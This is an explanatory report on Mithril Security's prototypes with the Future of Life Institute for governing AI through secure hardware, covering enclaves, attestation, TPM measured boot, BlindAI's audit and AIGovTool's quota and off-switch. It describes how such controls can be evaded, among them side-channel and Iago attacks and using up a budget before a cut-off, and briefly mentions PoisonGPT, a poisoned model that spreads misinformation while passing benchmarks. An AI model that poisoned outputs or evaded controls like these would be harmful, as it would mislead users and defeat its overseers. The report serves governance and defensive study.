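# Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute: prototypes for governing AI with secure hardware

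## What secure hardware can prove, and why AI governance wanted it

Mithril Security was a Paris startup that wrote open-source software for running AI models on secure hardware. This hardware included processors that can shield a program from the owner of the machine it runs on, and chips that keep a signed record of what a machine has loaded. In 2023 and 2024, Mithril built two proof-of-concept prototypes for AI governance with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. AIGovTool (November 2023) let a model's owner lend it out with a quota and an off-switch. AICert (version 1.0, July 2024) produced a signed record of how someone had fine-tuned a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. H Company, another French AI startup, bought Mithril later in 2024.

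### Rules that rest on the developer's word

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called its weights. People who use the model over the internet send text and get text back, but they never see that file. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) starts from the problem this creates. A developer may train a model that meets some safety requirement, but nobody outside the company can confirm that the server is running that model. Outsiders also cannot tell when a malicious company is serving a harmful one.

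Even if a developer publishes a model's weights, training code and data, everyone else has to take it on trust that the code and data produced those weights. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, point out that the same training code, run twice on the same data, can give different weights. An auditor therefore can't check the claim by retraining the model and comparing the results, and for a large model retraining would cost too much anyway.

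The EU AI Act and the proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act have the same problem, because they call for documentation of how a model was trained, including the computing power used, and the developer writes that documentation. Aguirre and Millet argue that it can be incomplete even without bad faith, since AI development is experimental and competitive, and a company has a strong incentive to leave out the unplanned runs it needed to get a working product. They also list ways to cheat, such as training on the test questions or deploying a different model from the one an auditor certified.

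Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang make the same complaint in a more recent paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They observe that governance frameworks increasingly single out models by the total computing used to train them, while enforcement "rests on self-reporting". A government that doesn't trust a company's reports is even less likely to trust a rival government's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern to treaties, under which states might need to check that other states deploy powerful models widely only after evaluating the risks.

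### One exchange between a verifier and a remote machine

The tutorial Confidential Computing Explained uses the example of a hospital that wants to send recordings of medical notes to a transcription program on an AI company's server. As the verifier, the hospital wants to know that the server is running the expected program and that the company's staff can't read the recordings.

The hospital first needs a way to identify a program exactly. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, changing one character gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. The hospital can hash the published program and keep the 32-byte result as its fingerprint.

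The program also has to run somewhere the company can't look into, called an enclave or trusted execution environment. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023), an industry document from the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines an enclave by three properties: outsiders cannot view the data in use inside it, alter that data, or alter the running code. Intel SGX, a set of processor instructions, creates such enclaves on Intel CPUs. The processor decrypts data only for work inside the enclave. It encrypts the results again before they go back to main memory, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. An administrator who copies the server's whole memory therefore gets ciphertext. Debugging tools don't help either, since enclaves disable breakpoints and traces, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's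 *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025).

None of this is visible from the hospital. A server can claim to have an enclave as easily as it can claim anything else, so the exchange has to go roughly like this:

1. The company starts the transcription program in an enclave, and the processor hashes the code as it loads.
2. The program creates an encryption key inside the enclave, along with a certificate that goes with the key. The private half of the key never leaves.
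3. The hardware signs a report containing the hash of the code and the hash of the certificate. The signing key traces back to Intel.
4. The hospital checks the signature, compares the code hash with its own 32 bytes, and compares the certificate hash with the certificate on the connection it has just opened.
5. If all three checks pass, the hospital sends the recordings.

The signed report is called an attestation. Attested TLS uses TLS, the ordinary encryption behind secure websites, but the connection goes ahead only after these checks.

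Ordinary TLS protects data on its way to the server, but not from the people who run the server. Attestation without the certificate check in step 4 also leaves a gap. Mithril Security's *Attested TLS* describes how a dishonest server could sit in front of a genuine enclave, pass along the enclave's report, and receive the recordings itself. Including the certificate's hash in the report prevents this, because the dishonest server would have to present the enclave's certificate, which it can't use without the private key.

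The program also has to start without any secrets in it and receive them after attestation. ANSSI notes that the processor needs the initial code unencrypted to start it, so anything included in the program at that stage is readable. AIGovTool protected a model this way. According to Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*, the enclave started with no model in it, and the owner's server sent the weights once the attested connection was up.

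A matching hash shows which program is running, but someone still has to read the code to find out whether the program is any good. If the transcription program writes every recording to a public folder, attestation will simply confirm that this is the program in the enclave.

Homomorphic encryption, a purely mathematical alternative to secure hardware, computes on data without ever decrypting it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for AI inference (running a trained model) at the necessary scale and speed. Enclaves were attractive because they were much faster. According to a HackerNoon profile of Mithril's chief executive, the privacy tools he had seen at Microsoft were often thousands of times slower than ordinary computation, while enclaves were around 20% slower. The profile is promotional and doesn't tie the 20% to a particular workload, so its figures are only a rough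 indication of the gap.

### Measured boot

SGX attests to one program, whereas a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) records everything a machine loads from the moment it switches on. A TPM is usually a small security chip on the motherboard. Nobody can later edit its record without detection. The TPM doesn't run the AI program or stop a modified machine from starting.

The record sits in a set of Platform Configuration Registers, or PCRs. Each register begins at zero when the machine starts (a few begin at another fixed value). Before a component runs, the component before it hashes it and passes the hash, called a measurement, to the TPM. The TPM then updates the register by one rule:

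PCR_new = SHA-256(PCR_old || measurement)

The two bars mean "joined end to end". Trusted Firmware-A's *Measured Boot Design* explains that the whole operation, called extending, is the only way to change the register's value, so software cannot remove or overwrite an earlier measurement. Only a restart clears the register.

Take a machine that loads two things, a bootloader with hash A and then an operating system kernel with hash B. The register goes through these values:

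- Start: P0 = 0
- After the bootloader: P1 = SHA-256(P0 || A)
- After the kernel: P2 = SHA-256(P1 || B)

A verifier who knows A and B can calculate P2 in advance. Suppose an attacker swaps in a modified bootloader with hash A\*. The firmware measures the bootloader before running it, so the register holds P1\* = SHA-256(P0 || A\*), which differs from P1. Even though the kernel is unchanged, the final value is then SHA-256(P1\* || B), not P2.

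The modified bootloader can't undo the firmware's measurement of it. It now controls the machine, so it can send the TPM false measurements of everything that loads afterwards, for example by loading a doctored kernel and reporting the genuine hash B. But to bring the register to P2, it would need a value X for which SHA-256(P1\* || X) = P2, and finding one would take about 2^256 guesses. Restarting doesn't help, because the firmware measures the bootloader again during startup.

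The argument depends on each component measuring the next one before handing over control, but nothing measures the first piece of firmware before it runs. That firmware and the TPM form the root of trust, which a verifier must assume is trustworthy for the other checks to be valid.

The TPM shows its registers to an outsider by producing a quote, a report of the PCR values signed with a key that stays inside the TPM. Mithril Security's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)* describes two ways of checking a quote. For components that stay the same from boot to boot, such as firmware, the verifier compares the register with an expected value, the "golden measurement". For things that vary, such as configuration files, the machine also sends a log of every event that went into the register. The verifier replays the log through the extend rule and checks that the result matches the signed value,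 which it won't if the log has been altered.

One practical weakness, though, is that somebody has to supply the golden measurements, because even a perfect quote is useless to a verifier with nothing to compare it with. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* points out that no public database of known-good TPM measurements has ever existed, though the chips have been standard for twenty years. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* explains that Mithril got round this for AICert by supplying a fixed system image that anyone could inspect.

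The same rule works for files unrelated to booting, and AICert is built on this. Software can hash a dataset or a set of model weights and extend a register with the result, and the quote then covers those as well.

### Whom the verifier has to trust

People who rent a cloud server generally get a virtual TPM, or vTPM, rather than a physical one. The cloud provider implements the vTPM in software through the hypervisor, the layer that divides a physical server into virtual machines. This considerably affects how much a quote can prove.

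| | Intel SGX | TPM or vTPM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the hardware measures | One program | Firmware, bootloader, operating system, and any files that software adds |
| Encrypts memory | Yes | No |
| Works with GPU workloads | No, CPU only | Yes, it can record the software of a machine that has GPUs |
| Whom the verifier trusts | Intel, and the code in the enclave | The chip's maker (for a vTPM, the cloud provider), all the measured software, and whoever could read the memory from outside |

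The second row matters most. A TPM can prove what the machine loaded, but it doesn't hide any data. Mithril was open about this for BlindLlama, its later TPM-based system, where confidentiality came from reviewing the server software to make sure it leaked no data, then using the TPM to prove that the reviewed software was what had loaded. This protects the data from an administrator who tries to log in or change the software, but not from someone who reads the memory through the hypervisor or with physical equipment, because the data in memory is unencrypted and reading it doesn't change the TPM's registers.

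Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* states that the cloud provider "is trusted". Whether this is acceptable depends on who might cheat. It seems reasonable for a record of how a company fine-tuned a model on rented machines, because the company is the party under suspicion and the cloud provider has no obvious reason to help it cheat. It would not work for lending a valuable model to someone who runs it on their own hardware, because the party under suspicion would also be supplying the evidence. AIGovTool therefore used SGX.

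SGX removes the need to trust the operator but still requires trust in Intel. Its guarantees depend on the signing keys staying secret and the processor measuring software correctly. FLI acknowledged in its 2023 announcement that specific hardware attacks still needed mitigation.

Mithril's use of "enclave" can mislead, because the word sometimes meant encrypted memory and sometimes a locked-down, measured machine without it. Millet calls the TPM-based AICert "enclave-based" in *AICert v1.0*, although the Confidential Computing Consortium (2022) treats TPMs as a separate class of technology from trusted execution environments. The company also used "enclave" for BlindLlama.

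### The startup and the institute

Daniel Huynh (chief executive), Raphaël Millet (chief operating officer) and Mehdi Bessaa (chief technology officer) founded Mithril in April 2021. In *Our Journey To Democratize Confidential AI*, Huynh recalls working on privacy-enhancing technologies at Microsoft in 2020 and pitching the idea to Millet, then a consultant helping banks adopt AI services. Millet had struggled to evaluate outside software for those banks without compromising their security. Mithril wanted to let hospitals and banks use outside AI without exposing their data, as in the hospital example above. Governance was not part of the original plan, but the same arrangement can protect a model's weights when the model is lent to an untrusted host.

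FLI was founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. It was behind an open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Anyone who proposes such a limit on training has to explain how violations would be detected. Computing power is a natural thing to limit because it can be counted. In its announcement with Mithril, FLI suggested that hardware could prove how many passes a developer had made through a dataset, and so whether the training had crossed a threshold. This was meant to answer critics who called such limits "unenforceable or enforceable only with intrusive surveillance".

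In a testimonial on Mithril's website (*Bringing Transparency and Privacy in AI*), Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, expressed hope that hardware-backed limits might protect users' privacy, developers' intellectual property and the public interest at the same time. FLI also imagined the United States leasing advanced models to allied countries without revealing the weights to the ally or the ally's data to the United States.

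### Main events, 2021 to 2025

- April 2021: Huynh, Millet and Bessaa found Mithril Security.
- 11 February 2022: Huynh, in *This Is Mithril Security*, announces the coming open-source release of BlindAI, software for running AI models privately in SGX enclaves.
- 2022: Mithril raises a pre-seed round, by Huynh's dating; Nordic 9's *Mithril Security raises €1.2M in a pre-seed round* (2023) lists it in May 2023.
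- 13 June 2023: Quarkslab, a security firm, publishes a note on its audit of BlindAI.
- Mid-2023: Mithril publishes PoisonGPT, a doctored language model that spreads misinformation and still passes standard benchmarks.
- September 2023: Huynh presents BlindLlama, for large language models, in an update to *Introducing BlindAI, an Open-Source, Privacy-Friendly AI Deployment in Rust*.
- 30 November 2023: FLI and Mithril publish AIGovTool.
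- Early 2024: Huynh moves the company's resources to LaVague, a framework for web agents, according to Sifted's *H Company quietly acquires open-source AI agents startup* (2025).
- 23 July 2024: FLI and Mithril present AICert.
- Second half of 2024: H Company completes its purchase of Mithril.
- 1 May 2025: Sifted reports the sale.
- August 2025: AICert is "still under development" and unfit for production use, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*.

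## BlindAI: private AI inference in an Intel enclave

BlindAI, Mithril's first product, let people send data to an AI model on someone else's server without revealing the data to the server's operator. The company later built AIGovTool on top of it. BlindAI supported inference but not training, according to *BlindAI Core*, Mithril Security's guide to the self-hosted version. Mithril also offered a hosted version, BlindAI API. According to Mithril Security's *How is BlindAI structured?*, its first model was Whisper, which turns speech into text.

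### From X-ray to answer

Mithril's tutorials use the example of a startup with a model, COVID-Net, that estimates from a chest X-ray whether a patient has Covid-19. A hospital wants the estimates but can't let the startup see its patients' scans.

BlindAI has two halves. The server is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents most of the memory errors that attackers exploit in C programs. The client is a Python library, which the startup and the hospital each install on their own machines. A query goes like this:

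1. Mithril builds the server and records the enclave's hash and settings in a small file, the manifest. Every copy of the client includes the manifest for the latest official release.
2. The startup launches the server on a machine with SGX.
3. The startup's client asks for proof, and the server replies with a quote. The client runs the usual attestation checks, taking the expected hash and settings from its manifest. If any check fails, it refuses to connect.
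4. The startup uploads its model, as a file in the ONNX format, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The server returns an ID for the model.
5. The hospital's client repeats the attestation for itself, then sends the X-ray and the model's ID over its own encrypted connection.
6. The server decrypts the X-ray inside the enclave and runs the model on it.
7. The result goes back over the same connection. For a positive X-ray in Mithril's demonstration, it is a probability of about 0.89.

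ONNX describes a model as a series of standard operations, such as matrix multiplications, and its weights. Developers can export models to ONNX from PyTorch and TensorFlow, the usual tools for building them. Inside the enclave, an engine called tract reads the ONNX file and runs the operations. Huynh explains that Mithril chose tract partly because it is small, so users have less code in the enclave to trust.

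The small engine left some work to the users. In a Microsoft Tech Community tutorial using Wav2vec2, another speech-to-text model, the developer adds a final layer to the model before exporting it, so that the enclave returns the most likely symbol at each moment instead of raw scores. The user's machine has to turn the audio into numbers before sending it, and then turn the returned symbols into text.

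The request for proof in step 3 travels over an unencrypted connection. This poses little risk because the quote contains no secrets and changing it would break the signature. Mithril Security's *Threat model* still calls for a separate encrypting proxy in front of this connection when BlindAI is in production.

SGX would also have allowed a looser check, in which the client accepts any program signed by a particular vendor. Mithril Security explains in its reply to the auditors, *BlindAI Core Security Assessment* (2023), that it rejected this option because users would then have to trust everything it made. Matching the exact hash is stricter but less convenient. Any change to the enclave's code changes the hash, so a client with the manifest for one release can't connect to a server running another.

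All of this depends on the client having the right manifest. Someone who can replace that file on the hospital's computer can make the client accept a different server program, as Mithril Security's *How does BlindAI protect your data?* acknowledges.

The COVID-Net and Microsoft tutorials both connect in simulation mode, which lets people try BlindAI without SGX hardware. In another tutorial, Mithril Security warns that a server in this mode has no hardware protection and must not be used in production. Anyone who copied the examples into a real service without changing that setting would have lost BlindAI's main benefit.

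### What the operator can and cannot see

The operator, meaning both the startup running the server and the cloud company that owns the machine, cannot read the X-ray, the result or the enclave's private key, even with full administrator rights. Mithril could not read them either when it hosted BlindAI itself, according to Mithril Security's *Presenting Mithril Cloud, the First Confidential AI as a Service Offering*.

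The startup knows the model it uploaded, but the cloud company doesn't, because the model also arrives encrypted and stays inside the enclave. AIGovTool later relied on this protection of the model.

The operator does keep control of the operating system, and that gives it several things to work with:

- It can see when encrypted messages arrive and leave, and how big they are.
- It can watch which parts of memory the enclave uses. Mithril Security's *Secure Enclaves* implies as much when it compares SGX with Nitro, Amazon's rival enclave, and lists the hiding of such access patterns as an advantage of Nitro. Attacks that work out secrets from indirect signs like these are called side-channel attacks.
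- It decides when each of the enclave's threads runs, so it can try to trigger bugs that depend on precise timing.
- It answers the enclave's requests to the operating system, and it can lie. A false length for an incoming message, for example, might make careless code read the wrong memory. Security researchers call this an Iago attack.
- It can switch the server off.

Mithril didn't try to prevent the last of these. SGX protects confidentiality and integrity but not availability, and BlindAI's threat model excludes both availability and attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a hospital worried about a startup that rents a cloud server, but much less so for AIGovTool, where the borrower may own the machine.

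The threat model scores each remaining threat by multiplying its impact by its likelihood, both on a scale of one to five. An unknown flaw in one of the libraries inside the enclave gets 5 × 3 = 15, which counts as high, and so do side-channel attacks. Iago attacks get 4 × 2 = 8, or medium.

Membership inference also scores 8 and is the only threat for which Mithril Security lists no mitigation in place. In this attack, someone queries the model and uses the answers to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. An enclave doesn't prevent this, because the attacker is using the model in the normal way.

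### Timings on an Intel Xeon

In a presentation from June 2022, Huynh (2022), in *How to reconcile AI and privacy*, compared four models inside and outside the enclave on an Intel Xeon Gold 6334:

| Model | Task | Outside (ms) | Inside (ms) | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | Text analysis | 49.7 | 58.0 | 17% |
| Wav2vec2 | Speech to text | 627.1 | 755.6 | 20% |
| Facenet | Face recognition | 44.7 | 46.3 | 3% |
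| YOLOv5 | Finding objects in images | 340.8 | 348.5 | 2% |

The 20% slowdown reported in the HackerNoon profile of Huynh matches the worst of these results. An extra eighth of a second is negligible for a hospital waiting for a transcript. The case for using enclaves instead of homomorphic encryption, which is far slower, was strong for models like these.

The choice of processor affected speed about as much as the enclave did. In the launch post for BlindAI, Wav2vec2 took 617 ms inside an enclave on an Intel Xeon Platinum 8370C, slightly less than it took on the Intel Xeon Gold 6334 without an enclave.

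Huynh's slides don't give the length of the inputs, the number of runs or the engine that ran the models outside the enclave. If that engine was also tract, the table's percentages measure only the overhead from SGX, and leave out any speed Mithril lost by choosing tract over a faster engine. In August 2022, Mithril published scripts for comparing tract, tract inside SGX and a rival engine, ONNX Runtime. The scripts are indexed by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects.

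The slides also don't explain why the image models slowed down so little. It is probably because SGX slows the movement of data between the processor and memory, but not arithmetic. Facenet and YOLOv5 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image and so do a lot of arithmetic for each number they fetch from memory. BERT and much of Wav2vec2 are transformers, which reuse their weights less when the input is short.

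Large language models are also transformers, but they are far bigger than BERT. The standard version of BERT has about 110 million parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Pattern Labs and Anthropic put today's largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion. BERT handles a text in one pass, whereas a chatbot makes a new pass for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes.

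A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. The Xeon Gold 6334 CPU can read at most about 200 gigabytes a second from memory, so one pass through the weights takes at least 0.7 seconds. At that rate, a 400-token answer would take nearly five minutes for a single user, not counting any overhead from the enclave. Data center GPUs read their memory roughly ten or more times faster.

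The slowdown from the enclave was probably not the main obstacle to running large models in BlindAI. A roundup by Prem AI, which has an interest in selling private AI, reports that CPU enclaves reduced the throughput of Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters by less than 10% and increased their response time by at most 20%. These figures are close to Mithril's range for much smaller models. But percentages don't show the total response time, and a response that takes five minutes without an enclave would still take six with a 20% increase.

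Mithril's benchmark scripts included one larger language model, named "gpt2.7b" in the instructions, presumably for its 2.7 billion parameters. The default run skipped it, so users had to specify it by name.

Confidential computing has since become available on GPUs. NVIDIA reports that its Blackwell chips run AI models at up to 98% of their normal speed with the protection switched on. Mithril's 2022 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much the protection slows inference now, as well as to how much it would have slowed a chatbot then.

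### The Quarkslab audit

Mithril hired Quarkslab in 2023 to look for weaknesses in BlindAI. The audit lasted 40 days, between January and March. Lauverjat writes in *BlindAI Passes an Independent Security Audit by Quarkslab* that the firm had previously audited OpenSSL, VeraCrypt and OpenVPN, and had published its own research on SGX.

The audit covered version 0.0.2 of BlindAI-preview, a reworked server that Mithril soon merged into the main project as BlindAI Core. Ecosyste.ms dates the preview's code repository to 16 January 2023, so the auditors were examining a very young project. The preview also differed from the software Huynh had launched in 2022, using a new toolkit for building enclaves (Fortanix EDP) and a new way for the client and server to communicate. The timings above predate these changes.

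Quarkslab audited BlindAI in three steps (Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi, 2023). The auditors first studied known attacks on SGX and on confidential computing in general. They then drew up a threat model and a test plan for BlindAI, covering attackers on the network and attackers who control the machine. Finally, they tested the server against that plan, concentrating on what seemed most relevant in the time available. The audit did not cover the Python client, the hosted API or BlindAI's support for Nitro.

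They reported eight findings, and Mithril replied to each:

| Finding | Severity | Mithril's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uploading many models can exhaust the server's memory | Low | Moved model management to a separate port for administrators |
| The enclave has no signature | Informational | Added a dummy signature |
| Apparent issues in rouille, the web-server library | Informational | Kept it as the safer choice for an enclave |
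| The code doesn't handle errors properly | Informational | Left it to improve as the project matured |
| Some functions can crash where they should handle an error | Informational | Left it to improve as the project matured |
| A value that should change with each request is always zero | Informational | Kept it, with a comment in the code to justify it |
| The client uses rapidjson, a library with a poor security reputation | Informational | Considered a replacement in Rust |
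| The library that encodes messages has no maintainer | Informational | Maintained its own copy |

The low-severity finding is a denial-of-service weakness that could let an attacker make the server unusable, but not read anyone's data. With the new port, ordinary users could no longer upload models, which blocked the attack Quarkslab described. Mithril Security admitted that other denial-of-service attacks were still possible.

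Its defense of rouille is persuasive. Code in an enclave has to stay secure even when the operating system is malicious, and ordinary web servers aren't designed for that. Timing bugs that are nearly impossible to exploit over the internet become serious when the attacker controls the scheduling. A small library that Mithril's engineers could read in full was arguably a better choice than a popular one too big to review, even if the small one had more ordinary bugs.

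Two of the other replies rely on the client, which is why it matters that the client was out of scope. An unsigned enclave starts in debug mode by default, which removes its protection. Mithril considered this harmless because the client checks for debug mode and would notice. The value that is always zero belongs to an exchange between BlindAI and the Intel component that signs its quotes. An impostor could perhaps take that component's place, but Mithril considered this harmless too, because whoever verifies the quote, which in BlindAI is the client, would detect the forgery.

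Both arguments look sound if the client works as intended, but Quarkslab hadn't tested whether it did. Goudarzi and colleagues warn that the client needs hardening too and "can easily become an entrypoint for malicious actors". An attacker who defeats the client doesn't have to break SGX, since the hospital would send its X-rays to the wrong server.

Quarkslab concluded that its audit found "nothing critical or exploitable in the end". Mithril described this result less carefully over time. In its written reply to the auditors, it listed the low-severity vulnerability and claimed only that nothing found could compromise the confidentiality or integrity of users' data. Lauverjat's announcement reported "no major issues or vulnerabilities", which could mean no major vulnerabilities or none at all. In the summer of 2024, Millet wrote in *Mithril Security Summer Update* that Quarkslab "found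 no vulnerabilities" and that the review "confirms the security of BlindAI".

Millet's first claim is slightly wrong, since Quarkslab reported one low-severity vulnerability in its summary. The second is a bigger stretch, because a time-limited test of the server can't confirm the security of the whole system when nobody tested the client. To Mithril's credit, its user documentation did state that the audit excluded the client, and it also disclosed the denial-of-service bug.

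For comparison, Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a much larger service that also runs AI in enclaves. Of the 28 issues found, Meta, which owns WhatsApp, fully resolved 16 before launch, partly addressed four, and chose to leave eight of low or informational severity. BlindAI's audit found fewer issues, but it had less code to examine and the auditors skipped part of it, so the shorter list doesn't show that BlindAI is safer. The comparison suggests that BlindAI's eight minor findings in an early version are a weak basis for calling it secure.

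The audit also came before AIGovTool, which Mithril developed in the second half of 2023. Both partners mentioned the audit when they announced the prototype. Neither claimed that Quarkslab had examined the new code, but readers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the quota and the off-switch had been audited.

### Why BlindAI stalled

BlindAI's SGX enclaves ran only on CPUs. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the models that customers wanted to use privately soon needed GPUs. For this reason, Millet later called it "quite unrealistic" to use BlindAI with large language models. The one chatbot in BlindAI's documentation, OpenChatKit, was available only on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, according to Mithril Security. Nitro users have to trust Amazon, and SGX was meant to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

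The ONNX requirement was a separate problem that GPUs alone wouldn't have solved. A working AI service is usually a whole application, with code that prepares the inputs, calls one or more models and processes the results. BlindAI could take only the model, so a company had to export it, rely on tract to support every operation in it, and rebuild the rest of the application around the enclave. Mithril dropped this requirement in its next product. Huynh's *Announcing Blindbox, a Secure Infrastructure Tooling to Deploy LLMs* presents a tool that could wrap any Docker image, the standard package for a complete application.

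Work on BlindAI faded soon after the audit. A list of code changes on Ecosyste.ms shows a fix for one of Quarkslab's findings and an update of the software's dependencies, followed almost entirely by corrections to links and documentation. A user later asked for support for newer types of enclave from Intel, AMD and Arm, and the request was still open when the site recorded the list. The same user reported that they could not run the server on the Azure machines Mithril recommended.

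Mithril then redesigned its system around GPUs and called it BlindLlama. In its 30 November 2023 post announcing AIGovTool, Mithril stated that BlindAI "is no longer maintained". FLI's announcement that day described BlindAI as open source and audited but didn't mention that maintenance had ended. FLI did caution that the prototype wasn't necessarily deployable as it stood, but it attributed this to the speed of CPUs and attacks on the hardware.

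The end of maintenance is a serious problem for security software. Mithril's threat model rated a newly discovered flaw in one of BlindAI's libraries as a high risk, and Mithril planned to protect against such flaws by installing updates as soon as they came out. It had also promised to maintain its own copy of the abandoned encoding library. Without that work, any new flaw in those libraries would stay in the enclave, and attestation would still confirm that the server was running exactly the official code. By May 2024, the project's GitHub page, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, carried a warning in bold: "you should not use BlindAI for processing sensitive data".

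## AIGovTool: lending a model with a quota and an off-switch

BlindAI was mainly for people who had to send data to a machine they didn't control. AIGovTool, Mithril's first project with FLI, reused BlindAI's enclave for a company that has to send its model to such a machine.

### The custodian and the borrower

In this scenario, a custodian owns a powerful model. A borrower wants to run the model on its own infrastructure, but the custodian doesn't trust the borrower with the weights.

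AI companies usually avoid this problem by keeping the model on their own servers, where they can count a customer's queries, limit them or cut the customer off. But customers then have to hand over their data.

If the company installs the model on the customer's premises instead, the data stays where it is, but the company loses all of that control. Mithril Security says the customer can then extract the weights "with relative ease" and without the company noticing. Millet adds that the company cannot tell whether the customer is misusing the model.

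AIGovTool was an attempt to give the custodian the control of an online service over a model running on someone else's site. The Future of Life Institute and Mithril listed three guarantees that the custodian would want:

- The borrower can't directly access the model's weights.
- The custodian gets trustworthy reports of how much computing the borrower does with the model.
- The custodian has an off-switch that the borrower can't remove.

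FLI's most ambitious example was the United States leasing advanced models to its allies. FLI mentioned only the secrecy of the weights and of the ally's data, but the off-switch would probably matter just as much. The United States could use it to withdraw the model after a coup or a broken agreement, which would be impossible if the ally had an unencrypted copy of the weights. The ally might refuse such a lease because its access would depend on a foreign government keeping a server running.

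The borrower needs protection too. Mithril Security's *Docs & Security* describes AIGovTool as guaranteeing privacy for the end user's data as well as for the weights. But the enclave's messages to the custodian's server are encrypted, so the borrower can't tell by watching the network whether they contain its queries as well as the usage reports. To find out, the borrower has to read the source code, which Mithril published, and verify that the enclave is running that code.

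### Three programs and nine steps

AIGovTool consists of three programs. The custodian server stays with the custodian. It sends out the model, tracks usage and acts as the off-switch. The enclave server runs the model on the borrower's infrastructure. The end-user client sends queries to the enclave server, for example from the computer of an employee of the borrower.

Mithril Security describes the whole cycle in nine steps, the last three of which happen only when needed:

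1. The custodian ships the enclave server to the borrower.
2. The custodian starts its own server, sets the number of requests the end user can make at first, and waits for the enclave server to connect.
3. The enclave server starts up with no model in it. It contacts the custodian server and sends an attestation report.
4. The custodian server checks the report and sends the model over the attested connection.
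5. The end user sends a query to the enclave.
6. The enclave checks that the user is within budget, runs the model and returns the result.
7. If the budget has run out and the user sends another query, the enclave asks the custodian server to extend it.
8. The custodian approves or denies the extension.
9. The custodian can shut down its server at any time, after which any further queries fail.

It isn't entirely clear what the custodian ships in step 1. Mithril writes in one place of shipping "a hardware enclave", which suggests a physical machine with an Intel processor. Elsewhere, the borrower deploys the enclave server, and Mithril's test instructions use rented cloud machines, in which case the custodian would send only software. The attestation in step 3 works the same way in both cases.

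### Why the enclave starts empty

The custodian can't package the weights with the enclave software, because anything in that package can be read before the enclave starts. The borrower therefore starts with an enclave that contains only open-source code.

By the time it sends the model, the custodian has established three things about the machine at the other end.

The lender can first confirm that the enclave contains the right code, including the budget check. The borrower has the source code and could easily delete that check, but a modified program fails attestation, as Mithril Security's *SGX vs Nitro* explains. A borrower who removed the check would therefore not receive the model.

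The custodian also knows that the processor is isolating the enclave's memory. This rules out a server in simulation mode, for instance.

Finally, the two sides have agreed on a symmetric key, which both encrypts and decrypts. The borrower can record every byte of the encrypted model as it crosses the borrower's network, but only the enclave and the custodian have the key.

The order of these events makes the off-switch hard to remove. The borrower has to run the genuine code to get the model, and can't change the code afterwards because the processor prevents outsiders from altering a running enclave.

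Restarting the enclave shouldn't help the borrower either. Mithril Security (2023) told Quarkslab that BlindAI kept no data after an enclave shut down, and that it wanted to preserve this property. AIGovTool was based on BlindAI, so a restarted enclave would presumably be empty. The borrower would have to ask the custodian for another copy of the model, and the custodian could refuse.

Mithril called the arrangement "AI DRM". DRM, or digital rights management, is the technology that film and music companies use to control copies on their customers' devices. AIGovTool has an advantage over DRM for films because a customer can record a film as it plays on the screen, whereas a model's user gets the answers without ever needing to see the weights. A borrower could still train an imitation on the answers, which an enclave can't prevent, but a quota limits how many answers the borrower can collect.

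Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes another way to deliver a model to an enclave. The provider sends the weights in an encrypted file and releases the decryption key only after verifying the enclave. This is more practical for large models, because the provider could send a 140-gigabyte file in advance by any convenient route and would only have to send the very small key after attestation. AIGovTool sent the model itself, which was manageable because the model in its demonstration was small.

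In Red Hat's design, the end user also verifies the enclave before sending any data. Mithril doesn't mention such a check in its nine steps, although BlindAI's client performed one and AIGovTool's borrower would want it too.

### A budget of five queries

Suppose a startup lends a hospital COVIDNet, the chest X-ray model from Mithril's BlindAI tutorials. This time the enclave is on the hospital's server, and the startup has set a quota of five queries.

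The hospital sends five X-rays and gets five answers. When it sends a sixth, the enclave rejects it and sends the startup's server a request for a larger query budget. The startup approves another five queries. The hospital resends the sixth X-ray, gets an answer, and has four queries left.

Then the two fall out over an unpaid bill, and the startup shuts down its server. The hospital sends a seventh X-ray.

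Mithril describes the enclave's budget check in two different ways, and whether the hospital gets an answer depends on which is right. In Mithril's account of the demonstration, the enclave server checks with the custodian server before every inference, so the seventh X-ray would fail even though the hospital has four queries left. In the nine-step cycle, the enclave seems to check the budget by itself and to contact the custodian only when the budget has run out. The hospital would then get answers for the seventh through tenth X-rays, and the eleventh would fail because nobody would be there to approve an extension.

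### How quickly the off-switch works

These are the practical differences between the two designs:

| | Enclave asks before every query | Enclave counts by itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the off-switch takes effect | At the next query | When the remaining budget runs out |
| What the custodian knows about usage | The current number of queries | Only that the user has finished a budget |
| Connection to the custodian | Needed for every query | Needed to load the model and extend the budget |
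| If the custodian's server crashes | The model stops working at once | The model works until the budget runs out |

With a budget of five queries, the delay hardly matters. But a hospital that sends 500 X-rays a day might reasonably have a budget of 10,000. If the enclave counts queries by itself and the startup shuts down its server right after granting that budget, the hospital can keep using the model for 20 days. A borrower who expected to be cut off could also use up the whole budget in one night.

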